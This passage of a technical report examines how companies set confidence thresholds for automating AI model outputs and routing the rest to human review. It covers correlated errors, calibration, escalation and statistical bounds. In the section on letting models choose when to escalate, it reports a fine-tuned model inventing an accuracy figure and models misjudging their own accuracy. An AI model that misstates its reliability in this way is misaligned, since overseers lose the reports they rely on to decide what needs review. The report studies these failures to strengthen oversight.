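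Shared errors are especially harmful if each model is also confident in them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with two Claude models on 46 hard science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. That is 67%, compared with the 31% expected from each model's answering patterns. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong. Average confidence in the shared wrong answers was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for the Claude models. The sample is small, but it suggests that some confident errors would pass both a single model's confidence score and a check by another developer's model.

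### Voting and flagging on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper does not include the method for calculating this average or the level expected by chance, so the 87% is not comparable with the 60% on HELM. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, a question that only one model missed would count as 100%, and two models choosing wrong options at random would average 67%.

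A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with an average of 74.6% for the individual models and 90.5% for the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If every model had the average accuracy and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 98% of the time, so shared errors made the vote much less accurate.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the models collectively know the answer.

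They conclude that reliability has to come from better models or authoritative sources rather than consensus. They tested consensus only as a way to choose answers, but their counts can also be used to estimate how well it would work for deciding which answers to automate. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. Automating Gemini's answer only when the other 14 models gave the same one would therefore release 95 correct answers and at most five wrong ones, stopping at least 24 of Gemini's 29 errors.

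The gate works even though the vote fails, because one different answer from another model is enough to flag Gemini's error, even if that answer is also wrong. A vote corrects the error only if the right answer is the most common one.

However, the gate would also send 181 of Gemini's 276 correct answers to review, leaving coverage at 31% to 33%. The weakest model was right on only 176 questions, so it alone would send at least 100 of Gemini's correct answers to review. A gate with fewer, better models would automate more. The study did not test Gemini's own confidence, which might have picked out an equally accurate third of the answers without any other model.

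Some of the shared errors came from the questions themselves. Of the five questions that every model missed, one required a document the models did not have, one was ambiguous and one concerned a point on which legal doctrine is divided. For the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none".

### Forecasts measured against a shared outcome

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even stronger overlap in forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, whose outcomes were already known. Their errors, measured as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Spiro cites Mannes and colleagues (2014) for a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, and concludes that the three models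 are in effect one forecaster with some noise.

Subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts creates a correlation by itself. If two people each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, both are off by 0.5 in the same direction on every toss. Their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake. More generally, suppose each forecast is the best available probability plus independent noise with variance σ², and let V be the variance that comes from the outcome being unpredictable. Then

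error correlation = V/(V + σ²)

The combined forecast of Metaculus users had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, which is a reasonable estimate of V. Two people whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 would then have Brier scores of about 0.084/0.3 = 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Two good forecasters with scores of 0.12 would have a correlation of 0.70, even if they shared no mistakes. The human range is therefore not a valid benchmark for the models' 0.77.

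The models still seem to share mistakes. Their errors had an average variance of about 0.163 and an average covariance of about 0.125. Subtracting 0.084 from each leaves 0.079 and 0.041, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. The subtraction assumes that the crowd was well calibrated and that the models knew nothing the crowd didn't. The second assumption is doubtful because the models' training data may have included some of the outcomes. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

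### Choosing a second model

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors in more recent models by having them judge which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with known answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.56. Using models from different developers made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 among leading commercial models from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

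The correlation between a leading commercial model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. However, the small models were wrong about a third of the time, which counts against using them as partners despite the low correlation. The table shows what each kind of partner would flag in 1,000 verdicts from a model that is 92% accurate, estimated from the group averages.

| Second model | Its accuracy | Error correlation | Errors flagged | Correct verdicts flagged | Verdicts automated | Accuracy of those verdicts |
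|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| leading commercial | 92% | 0.56 | 32 of 80 | 32 of 920 | 94% | 94.9% |
| small open-weight | 66% | 0.07 | 44 of 80 | 304 of 920 | 65% | 94.5% |

The small model flags 12 more errors, but it also flags 272 more correct verdicts. The partner model with more correlated errors is the better check here because it seldom contradicts a correct verdict. A company that chose the pair with the lowest error correlation would review far more answers for about the same accuracy.

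The accuracy of each model also matters in voting. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models made independent errors, the best group of a given size would be the most accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small models to six commercial ones raised the accuracy of the vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a vote of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. On 300 pairs about safety, where the small models were nearly as accurate as the commercial ones, the mixed group's vote was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

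Tieman and Markou offer a way to look for pairs of models with less correlated errors without using labelled answers. They collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space software saves by compressing two models' responses together. A large saving means the responses share patterns. After adjusting for how often each character appears, they found that pairs with fewer shared patterns made fewer of the same errors on all ten benchmarks. The corrected rate of shared errors fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. How similar the responses were in meaning made almost no difference.

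This could help a company shortlist models to pair, but the relationship is modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Tieman and Markou did not test whether pairs chosen this way work better together.

To measure shared errors directly, a company needs answers that people have checked. If it uses a second model to grade the first, it will count every shared error as correct. Based on the HELM estimate, a grader as accurate as the model it grades would miss about 34% of the model's errors when both have average accuracy and 45% when both are more accurate. Kim and colleagues found that model graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer.

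## Evidence from review workflows

A company can measure a gate's errors by auditing its results on live work or by replaying it on past cases that people have already labelled. A replay is cheaper and safer, but it usually omits the reviewers and the changes that follow deployment.

### Voting on invoices at Spotify

Spotify's *Building Confidence* (2024) describes a method the company deployed for reading suppliers' invoices, which arrive in many languages and layouts. Spotify needed confidence scores to decide which readings a person should check and to comply with rules on financial controls.

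Spotify tested three kinds of confidence score. The first came from a separate model, which Spotify calls a calibrator, that judged each output. Its scores were hard to interpret and changed from run to run. The second, the average token log-probability, had no clear correlation with accuracy for any field. The third, the share of five models that agreed on a reading, had a strong positive correlation with accuracy, so Spotify chose voting.

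This directly supports using several models on the same kind of document as the invoice example. It does not establish that one model would have been insufficient, because an average log-probability can hide one doubtful digit, as in the earlier example of a smudged total, and Spotify reports no test of a probe or of repeated samples from one model. Spotify also gives no error rate for the readings it accepted.

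A trained calibrator might have done better too. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 32,000 graded responses from seven language models. On benchmark questions held out of training, it predicted which responses were correct with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.53 for a language model judge and 0.61 for verbalized confidence. Like the text-only classifiers of Alves and Vermeersch, it needs no token probabilities.

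Spotify had to adjust its voting method in several ways. It weighted each model's vote by that model's accuracy and used Platt scaling to correct the scores for each field. For long text such as addresses, it tried two ways of grouping similar answers, but both missed differences such as that between the digit 0 and the letter O. It therefore split addresses into street, city, state and postcode and compared the parts.

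A small panel also gives a coarse score. With seven equal votes, the score moves in steps of 14 percentage points, and a threshold of 90% requires all seven models to agree. Spotify experimented with giving each of the seven models five different prompts. In its example, the score rose from 86% (six of seven) to 94% (33 of 35), which would pass the threshold. But five prompts to one model can all produce the same error, so the finer score needs its own calibration, and it takes five times as many model runs.

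### Mapping vehicle vulnerabilities with one model

In *When to Trust the Map*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a gate from repeated sampling and a second check by the same model. Carmakers' analysts have to translate public reports of software vulnerabilities, which describe technical flaws, into an attacker's goals and methods. The researchers had GPT-5.2 match reports to goal–method pairs from a standard list of attacks on vehicles. They replayed the gate on 58 expert-labelled reports from 2024 and 2025.

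The model listed possible goals five times, then possible methods five times for each goal. The consistency score of a goal-method pair is the share of runs that include the goal multiplied by the share that include the method. If a goal appears in four of five runs and a method in three of five, the score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. In a separate call, the model extracted facts from the report, rated how far they supported or contradicted each pair, and assessed whether they were sufficient to judge it. A logistic regression fitted on 62 other reports combined these signals into one probability.

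Software then accepted the pair automatically, sent it to an analyst or put it on hold until more evidence was available. The table gives the results for three acceptance thresholds. The last column covers only the pairs that each lower threshold adds.

| Threshold | Pairs accepted, of 185 | Correct | Accuracy | Accuracy of added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 49 | 43 | 88% | |
| 0.38 | 83 | 60 | 72% | 17 of 34 (50%) |
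| 0.21 | 125 | 67 | 54% | 7 of 42 (17%) |

All seven pairs on hold were wrong. At the strictest threshold, analysts would still have to review 129 pairs, of which 30 were correct.

Consistency across samples had an AUROC of 0.705, the evidence check 0.851, and both together 0.868. A structured check by the same model was therefore much more useful than repeated sampling. Self-judging did much worse in Alves and Vermeersch's test, but that test used a smaller model and a different task, and had no separate step to extract evidence. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that checks the pairs it proposed could confirm its own mistakes, and they did not test a checker from another developer.

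The strictest threshold is intended for systems that add accepted pairs to a vulnerability register without further review. About one entry in eight would then be wrong. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 78% to 96%, and accuracy stayed between 78% and 90% at other plausible thresholds. An organisation that needs 95% accuracy would need a better score or far more labelled reports to establish a suitable threshold.

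The gate also cannot accept a pair that the model never proposes. The experts assigned 98 pairs to the 58 reports, and the model missed 25 of those pairs. The accuracy of the accepted pairs does not include these omissions.

### Screening for rare cases

Omissions matter especially in systematic reviews, where researchers screen thousands of abstracts to find the few studies that qualify. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Abstract Screening towards Automated Systematic Reviews*, Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026) repeated this screening on 28 medical reviews containing 66,622 documents. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, all small models from 2024, answered questions about whether each study met the review's criteria. Software converted the answers to scores and ranked the studies.

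The table gives the work saved at 95% recall. This is the share of abstracts still unread when reviewers working down the ranking have found 95% of the relevant studies, minus the 5% they would save with a random order.

| Method | 8 reviews of diagnostic tests | 20 reviews of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 0.529 | 0.481 |
| GPT alone | 0.428 | 0.464 |
| Haiku alone | 0.407 | 0.430 |
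| average of all three | 0.680 | 0.606 |
| average after the models debate | 0.579 | 0.589 |
| average weighted by a larger model's ratings | 0.593 | 0.525 |

Averaging the scores of three small models worked better on both sets than using the best of them alone. Debate made the models' scores more alike, which may explain why averaging them afterwards saved less work. Running the larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the diagnostic reviews cost $653, compared with $44 for the three small models. The main comparison supports averaging small models, but it does not show whether one larger model would have done as well, because it does not include Gemini as a screener on its own. It also does not include repeated samples from any one model.

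These savings are theoretical, because finding the point of 95% recall requires already knowing which studies are relevant. In a new review, researchers don't have that information and must still decide when to stop reading.

Rare cases can also make a gate look safer than it is. Suppose 58 of 1,000 abstracts are relevant, and reviewers stop with 730 unread, three of them relevant. The error rate among the unread abstracts is 0.4%, but the review has missed 5% of the relevant studies.

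*DelistBench* (2026) gives a more extreme example from a replay on records for a database of corporate events. The gate accepted 72.7% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's records with an error rate of 3.7%, but most of the correct ones were negatives. Across the models tested, the gate accepted at most 18.9% of the positive records, and 44% to 71% of those it accepted were wrong. A company in this position could automate the negatives and send every predicted positive to a person, but it would only know to do this if it measured errors separately for each outcome.

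### Content moderation and human disagreement

People often disagree about whether a comment is toxic, whereas an invoice has one correct total. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) studied this problem by replaying decisions on 142,658 public comments, each with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. Yadav mainly tested a cheap commercial model, unnamed in the paper, that returns a probability instead of text. On 56 of the comments, Yadav compared it with 14 frontier models that wrote their probabilities as text.

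AUROC here measures how well a model separates comments that most raters called toxic from the rest, so it is not comparable with the AUROCs above for predicting whether an answer is correct. ECE here compares the model's probability with the share of raters who called the comment toxic.

| Model, as Yadav labels it | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.905 | 0.050 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.892 | 0.132 |
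| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.889 | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.887 | 0.076 |
| Gemini 3.8-flash | 0.883 | 0.110 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.879 | 0.189 |
| Gemini 3.1-pro | 0.875 | 0.072 |
| MAI-code-1.1-flash | 0.873 | 0.127 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.869 | 0.054 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.856 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.6-astra | 0.855 | 0.115 |
| Gemini 3.7-flash | 0.846 | 0.097 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.841 | 0.173 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.840 | 0.128 |
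| cheap model | 0.829 | 0.155 |

With so few comments, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Only GPT-5.6-sol was significantly better than the cheap model. The ECE figures are also noisy, but nothing in them suggests that a recent frontier model's raw probabilities are ready to use in a gate.

#### Why disputed comments are not always worth reviewing

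Yadav's main result is about which comments to send to a person for review. In the main example, the loss is 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one, and 0.5 for a review. If p is the share of raters who would call a comment toxic, the expected loss is 5p for leaving it up and 1 − p for removing it.

| Share calling it toxic | Leave up | Remove | Review | Saved by review |
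|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | nothing |
| 1 in 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | nothing |
| 90% | 4.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | nothing |

Raters disagree most when half of them call a comment toxic, but reviewing such a comment saves nothing because removing it costs no more than the review. A review saves most when one rater in six calls the comment toxic, even though most raters agree that it is harmless. Choosing comments for review by predicted disagreement therefore gives a different selection from choosing them by the predicted cost of a wrong decision.

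The cheap model's confidence, measured by how far its probability was from 0.5, was no better than chance at identifying the quarter of comments that raters disagreed about most (AUROC 0.46). Yadav got an AUROC of 0.75 by asking the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment contained a threat or an insult, and averaging its uncertainty over them.

The ranking reversed on cost. Choosing comments by the model's confidence scored 0.504 on a cost measure averaged over different review rates (lower is better). Choosing by the six questions scored 0.542, almost the same as choosing at random (0.546).

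The confidence score succeeded partly by luck. The model overestimated toxicity so much that when it gave a comment a raw probability of 0.5, only 24% of raters found the comment toxic, which is close to the one-in-six point where review is most valuable. After recalibration, choosing the comments nearest 0.5 scored 0.554, slightly worse than random. Yadav recommends calibrating the probability of toxicity, p, and reviewing the comments with the highest expected loss from an automatic decision, which is the smaller of 5p and 1 − p. This scored 0.505 without relying on lucky miscalibration.

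The six questions did not work on a set of hate-speech comments from another platform, where their AUROC was 0.52. Yadav also did not report the disagreement test for the 14 frontier models. But the cost calculation applies to any model or ensemble. If several models disagree about a comment because people would also disagree, their disagreement may be a poor guide to which decisions need review.

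### Letting the model choose when to escalate

An organisation could skip the score and prompt the model to decide whether to act or escalate to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested this with eight models on recorded human decisions. The four main tasks were to predict hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxicity labels and film preferences. The paper also tested the models on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, and every model escalated most of those cases.

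Each model first made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases, such as 91% for loan applicants with high credit scores. The researchers varied this figure to estimate the value at which each model would escalate half the time.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
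| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A low threshold means the model acts even when it is likely to be wrong. A threshold above 100% comes from extending the fitted line and means the model tends to escalate more than half of cases even at very high accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold.

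These prompts gave no costs, so no threshold was right or wrong. But if an error costs four times as much as a review and reviewers make no mistakes, acting has a lower expected cost than escalating only when accuracy is above 75%. GPT-5-mini would usually act at an accuracy of 65%, where the expected cost of errors is 1.4 times the cost of a review. GPT-5-nano would usually escalate at 85%, where the expected cost of errors is 0.6 times the cost of a review.

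Stating the cost ratio in the prompt raised the share of correct choices from 62% to 64% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 65% to 76% for GPT-5-mini. Adding more reasoning raised the shares further, to 79% and 87%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations made its choices almost perfect, even on a task it had not trained on. However, the prompt already stated the accuracy, so ordinary software could have compared it with the threshold. When the prompt omitted the accuracy, the fine-tuned model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of four it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

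The models' implied estimates of their own accuracy were also unreliable. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but they were 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of comments. An operator should therefore obtain a score, calibrate it and set the threshold in software, so the operator can adjust the threshold when costs change.

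### Accepted errors that nobody sees

When the gate accepts a wrong answer, the company may find out from a supplier's complaint, or it may never find out. If its only labels come from clerks' corrections, it has none for answers above the threshold, where it most needs to know the error rate. To measure that rate, it also has to have people check some of the accepted answers.

*A Confidence-Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks* (2025) describes such an audit of models that sorted passages of text into themes. Experts checked a 20% sample that included 242 automatically accepted items, and an item counted as an error if they overturned its label. This measures the gate's selective risk, provided the experts are right.

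*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that 76% of a system's checks on application forms needed no human intervention. That figure includes wrong results that a person could recognise at once, such as a misplaced digit. Someone still has to look at the result to catch such a mistake, which could be very expensive in an unreviewed payment. The 76% therefore measures saved work, not the share of results that could be accepted without review.

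### Reviewers who defer to the model

Reviewers also miss errors in the answers they check. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled text for subjective tasks, some with a model's suggestions and some without. Those who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the model's labels. Models scored much higher when graded against these labels than against labels from people who worked unaided.

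The same bias can distort an audit. Suppose a model misreads 100 of 1,000 invoices and clerks who see its readings accept 40 of the errors. The company's records will show an accuracy of 94% instead of 90%, and it may then lower the threshold. The company can avoid this by having auditors read the invoice before they see the model's answer. For ordinary reviews, Lonkar recommends showing the clerk the part of the document that supports each value.

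When a person and a model disagree, the model is not always wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert compared labels from people and a language model without knowing which were which, and consistently preferred the model's labels for 12 categories and the people's for 15. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) warns that sending a case to a person does not guarantee a better decision.

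The replays above mostly avoid this problem through their assumptions. Yadav treats a human review as settling the matter, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use recorded human choices as the correct answers. Heo and colleagues say their review tier still needs a field study with analysts. Until someone measures how reviewers perform, these studies can compare scores but cannot give the final error rate of the whole workflow.

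### Changes after the threshold is set

A threshold can miss its target error rate even when nothing obvious has changed. *DelistBench* set the gate for GPT-5.6 Luna on the calibration records with a target error rate of 5%, but the error rate on the test records was 6.8%.

Larger changes in the input can make a system unusable. Statistical offices convert free-text answers into standard categories, a task called coding. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) notes that the UK's Office for National Statistics listed automatic coding above a confidence threshold as one option in 2021. But *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites three occupation-coding systems that scored only 17%, 26% and 20% on data unlike the data they were built for. The company could face a similar, if smaller, shift when it takes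 on suppliers in a new country.

After a company replaces its model, a confidence score can still rank answers well, but its values may no longer match the answers' accuracy. When Hayes and colleagues applied their calibrator to four open models it had not been trained on, its AUROC was still 0.81, but its ECE was 0.26. Recalibrating on 100 labelled answers per model reduced the ECE to between 0.06 and 0.08. Without recalibration, a company that kept its old threshold would have been using the wrong one.

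An ensemble has more parts that can change. If Spotify replaces one of its five models, the vote shares change and the accuracy at each share may change too, so Spotify has to recheck the weights, calibration and threshold. A gate built on one model needs the same checks, but only when that model, its scoring method or its inputs change.

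## How to test whether one model is enough

A company estimates its gate's error rate by checking some of the answers the gate automates, and a small sample can make a bad gate look good. Before comparing one model with several, the company needs a way to set each gate's threshold so that the error rate stays below a stated limit.

### How many answers to check

Suppose the company has already fixed a threshold. It checks a random sample of n automated invoices and finds k errors. The exact binomial limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the error rate at which a sample of that size would contain k or fewer errors only 5% of the time. The company can then be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher. If k is zero, the limit U solves (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so

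U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The limit is above zero even if every checked answer is correct. To keep the limit at or below η, the company must check at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − η) answers and find no errors. Lonkar's example is a limit of 0.1%, which takes 2,995 answers. The table adds other limits and shows how much larger the sample must be if the company finds errors.

| Errors found | Answers needed for a 5% limit | For a 1% limit | For a 0.1% limit |
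|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,290 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good gate can easily fail at the minimum. A gate with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing no errors in 299 answers. If the company checks 1,049 answers and allows up to five errors, it gets the same 1% limit and the gate's chance of passing rises to about 57%. The company has to choose the sample size beforehand, because if it keeps checking invoices until the limit drops below 1%, it will pass bad gates more than 5% of the time.

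The calculation also treats every answer as an independent trial. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template are not independent, because a model that misreads one will probably misread the rest. Suppose the sample has ten invoices from each supplier, and errors within a supplier have a correlation of 0.2. A standard approximation divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 299 invoices then count as about 107 independent ones, and finding no errors puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 2.8% instead of 1%.

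### Choosing a threshold with Learn then Test

The binomial limit is valid only if the company fixed the threshold before it saw the labels. If it tries 50 thresholds on the same sample and keeps the most favourable one, that threshold may simply have been lucky. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis to reject is that the selective risk is above the target α. The p-value is the chance of seeing as few errors as the company did, or fewer, if the true rate were exactly α:

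p-value = P[Binomial(number automated, α) ≤ number of errors]

The Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple tests by dividing the permitted chance of a mistake, δ, by the number of thresholds. With fixed-sequence testing, the company can usually automate more answers. It tests thresholds from the strictest to the loosest, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. It can then use any threshold that passed, with at most a δ chance that the true selective risk exceeds α.

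The table shows an invented calibration sample with a 2% target and δ at 5%.

| Threshold | Automated | Errors | p-value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 2 | 0.013 | passes |
| 0.97 | 500 | 4 | 0.028 | passes |
| 0.95 | 600 | 7 | 0.087 | fails, so testing stops |
| 0.93 | 700 | 7 | 0.030 | not tested |

The company sets the threshold at 0.97. It cannot use 0.93, although that threshold would have passed on its own, because continuing to test after a failure would give bad thresholds extra chances to pass. With the Bonferroni correction, each p-value would have to be at most 0.0125, and no threshold would pass.

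The company must choose the order of the thresholds without looking at the labels, and it should not start with one that is too strict. With a 2% target, a threshold that automates fewer than 149 invoices in the sample fails even if all of them are correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied the method to an image classifier, using 5,000 calibration images and thresholds 0.001 apart. They left out any threshold that accepted fewer than 25 images.

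### Conformal risk control and abstention

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a simpler rule with a weaker guarantee. It applies to any loss with a known maximum B that never rises as the gate becomes stricter. With n labelled examples, the company picks the loosest threshold at which

[n/(n + 1)] × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The extra term B/(n + 1) allows for the next answer having the worst possible loss.

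*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies this to language models. The method samples several answers, scores each by how many of the others match it, and withholds the highest-scoring answer if its score is too low. The loss is 1 if the model answers and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. With 999 labelled invoices and α at 1%, the rule becomes (errors + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.01, so the company chooses the lowest threshold at which the gate automates at most nine wrong answers.

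The 1% limit is a share of all invoices, including those sent to review. If the gate automates only 200 of the 999 and nine are wrong, it meets the limit even though its selective risk, the error rate among automated invoices, is 4.5%. A company therefore cannot rely on this bound to promise its auditors that 99% of automated payments are correct.

Conformal risk control also can't bound selective risk directly. Keeping selective risk below α is the same as keeping the average of the following quantity at or below zero, where "automated" and "wrong" are each 1 or 0:

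automated × (wrong − α)

A stricter threshold lowers this average when it removes a wrong answer and raises it when it removes a correct one, so the loss is not monotone. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that are not monotone, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. They fix this by replacing each answer's loss with its highest value at any stricter threshold. For a gate, this sets the loss of every correct answer to zero while wrong answers still count against the limit, so the gate could automate nothing.

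*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two ways to handle a non-monotone loss, correcting it for each answer or correcting only its average over the sample. The second is less conservative but lacks the small-sample adjustment. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces monotonicity with stability, meaning that adding one example barely changes the chosen threshold's performance. For selective risk, Learn then Test is still more direct because it does not require monotonicity.

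The two methods also give different guarantees about the company's own gate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that conformal risk control bounds the error rate averaged over possible calibration samples. In the example with 999 invoices, the average error rate is 1%, but about 46% of calibration samples would produce a gate with a true rate above 1%. If the company wants to be 95% confident that the gate it uses has a true rate of at most 1%, it can allow only four automated errors in the sample instead of nine.

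Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe ways to turn the average bound into one that holds with high probability. A general inequality guarantees only that the rate has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20%, which is too weak to be useful here. Splitting the sample into three parts and using the strictest of the three thresholds guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 2.7%.

#### Answer sets from several models

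*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies a conformal rule to several models on multiple-choice questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate each question over four rounds and give a probability for every option. Software averages the probabilities and keeps each option whose average is above a calibrated cutoff. The system acts on the result if one option remains, and a person chooses if several do.

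The rule guarantees that the set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time, but the system can be less accurate than that on the questions it acts on. Suppose 950 of 1,000 sets contain the right answer, and the system acts on the 300 sets that have a single option. If all 50 misses are among those 300, the system is right on only 83% of them. The guarantee covers only a round chosen in advance, so it does not apply if the system stops as soon as one option remains.

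After the last round, the three models agreed on a wrong answer in 586 cases on the main benchmark, and the rule sent 81.9% of these to a person. Simple thresholds on the averaged probability or its entropy caught about as many. The conformal step therefore added a guarantee and a shortlist for the reviewer, but was not clearly better than the thresholds at catching errors.

### What the bounds assume

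Each bound holds only if future invoices resemble the calibration sample. Learn then Test assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source. Conformal risk control requires only exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the next one are equally likely to appear in any order. A new supplier with an unfamiliar layout breaks both assumptions.

A bound on the average error rate may not hold for every group. If a gate automates 1,000 invoices and makes ten errors, its error rate is 1%. But if 50 of the invoices are German and account for eight of the errors, the rate is 16% for German invoices and 0.2% for the rest. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jones and colleagues (2021) on how selective escalation can widen such gaps.

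Learn then Test can enforce a separate limit for each group that the company names beforehand, but it can't protect groups that the company didn't name. A threshold passes only if it passes in every named group. The company therefore needs enough automated invoices from each one. For a 1% limit, for example, it would need at least 299 German invoices, all read correctly.

The bounds hold no matter how bad the confidence score is. A system with a useless score can meet a 1% limit by automating almost nothing, so meeting the limit is not evidence that one model is enough. The test has to compare how much one model and several models can each automate under the same limit.

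### A non-inferiority test

The design below was put together for this report from existing ideas and is not an established protocol. It is based on non-inferiority trials of drugs, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Here, the single model passes only if the results show that it does not automate many fewer invoices than the alternatives.

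#### Limits fixed in advance

The company first writes down the highest selective risk it will accept, here 1%, and its margin, the largest loss of coverage it will accept in exchange for using one model. It can calculate the margin from its costs. At a 1% error rate, automating an invoice costs $0.50 in expected errors, while review costs $2.50, so each additional automated invoice saves $2.00. Suppose that each year the company handles 100,000 invoices and would spend $4,000 more to maintain several models than to maintain one. Using several models would recover that $4,000 if it allowed the company to automate 2,000 more invoices, so the margin is two percentage points of coverage.

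The company should also set limits on the errors it most needs to avoid, and good average results should not make up for exceeding one of those limits. Lonkar proves that any weighted average can hide such a failure. For example, a system that reads four fields perfectly and always gets the bank account wrong averages 80% over five equally weighted fields, which is higher than a system that reads every field with 75% accuracy. Lonkar also rules out relaxing a threshold after seeing the test errors.

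#### Equal total cost

Each option gets the same budget, here ten cents per invoice.

| Option | Answers per invoice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One large model | one answer from a ten-cent model | recalibrated token score or a probe |
| Repeated samples | ten answers from a one-cent model | agreement, with stated confidence if it helps |
| Several models | two answers from each of five one-cent models | agreement within and between models |

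The company should use measured prices. Pishehvar and colleagues estimated costs from the number of parameters and acknowledge that measured costs would be better. The company should also include the cost of labels. If a probe needed 75,000 invoices checked at $2 each, the labels would cost $150,000. Spread over a million invoices, that is 15 cents each, more than the whole budget. A company that already has reliable labels from past work would avoid most of this cost.

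The company should also fit every option's score on the same labelled invoices and make each option as strong as it can. Otherwise, a large model with a trained probe could beat five models with an unweighted vote only because nobody tuned the vote. To check that the test can detect a real advantage, the company can add invoices with known traps, such as a German supplier's total of 1.250, which means 1,250, and confirm that at least one option catches them. It should report the results on these invoices separately, because they would distort the ordinary error rate.

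#### Paired intervals

The company divides its labelled invoices into three sets. It fits the scores on the first set, uses Learn then Test to choose each option's threshold on the second, and uses the third only once, for the final comparison of all the options on the same invoices.

Let b be the number of the n test invoices that only the several-model gate automates, and c the number that only the single-model gate automates. Then

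- coverage lost by using one model: d = (b − c)/n
- standard error of d: √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n
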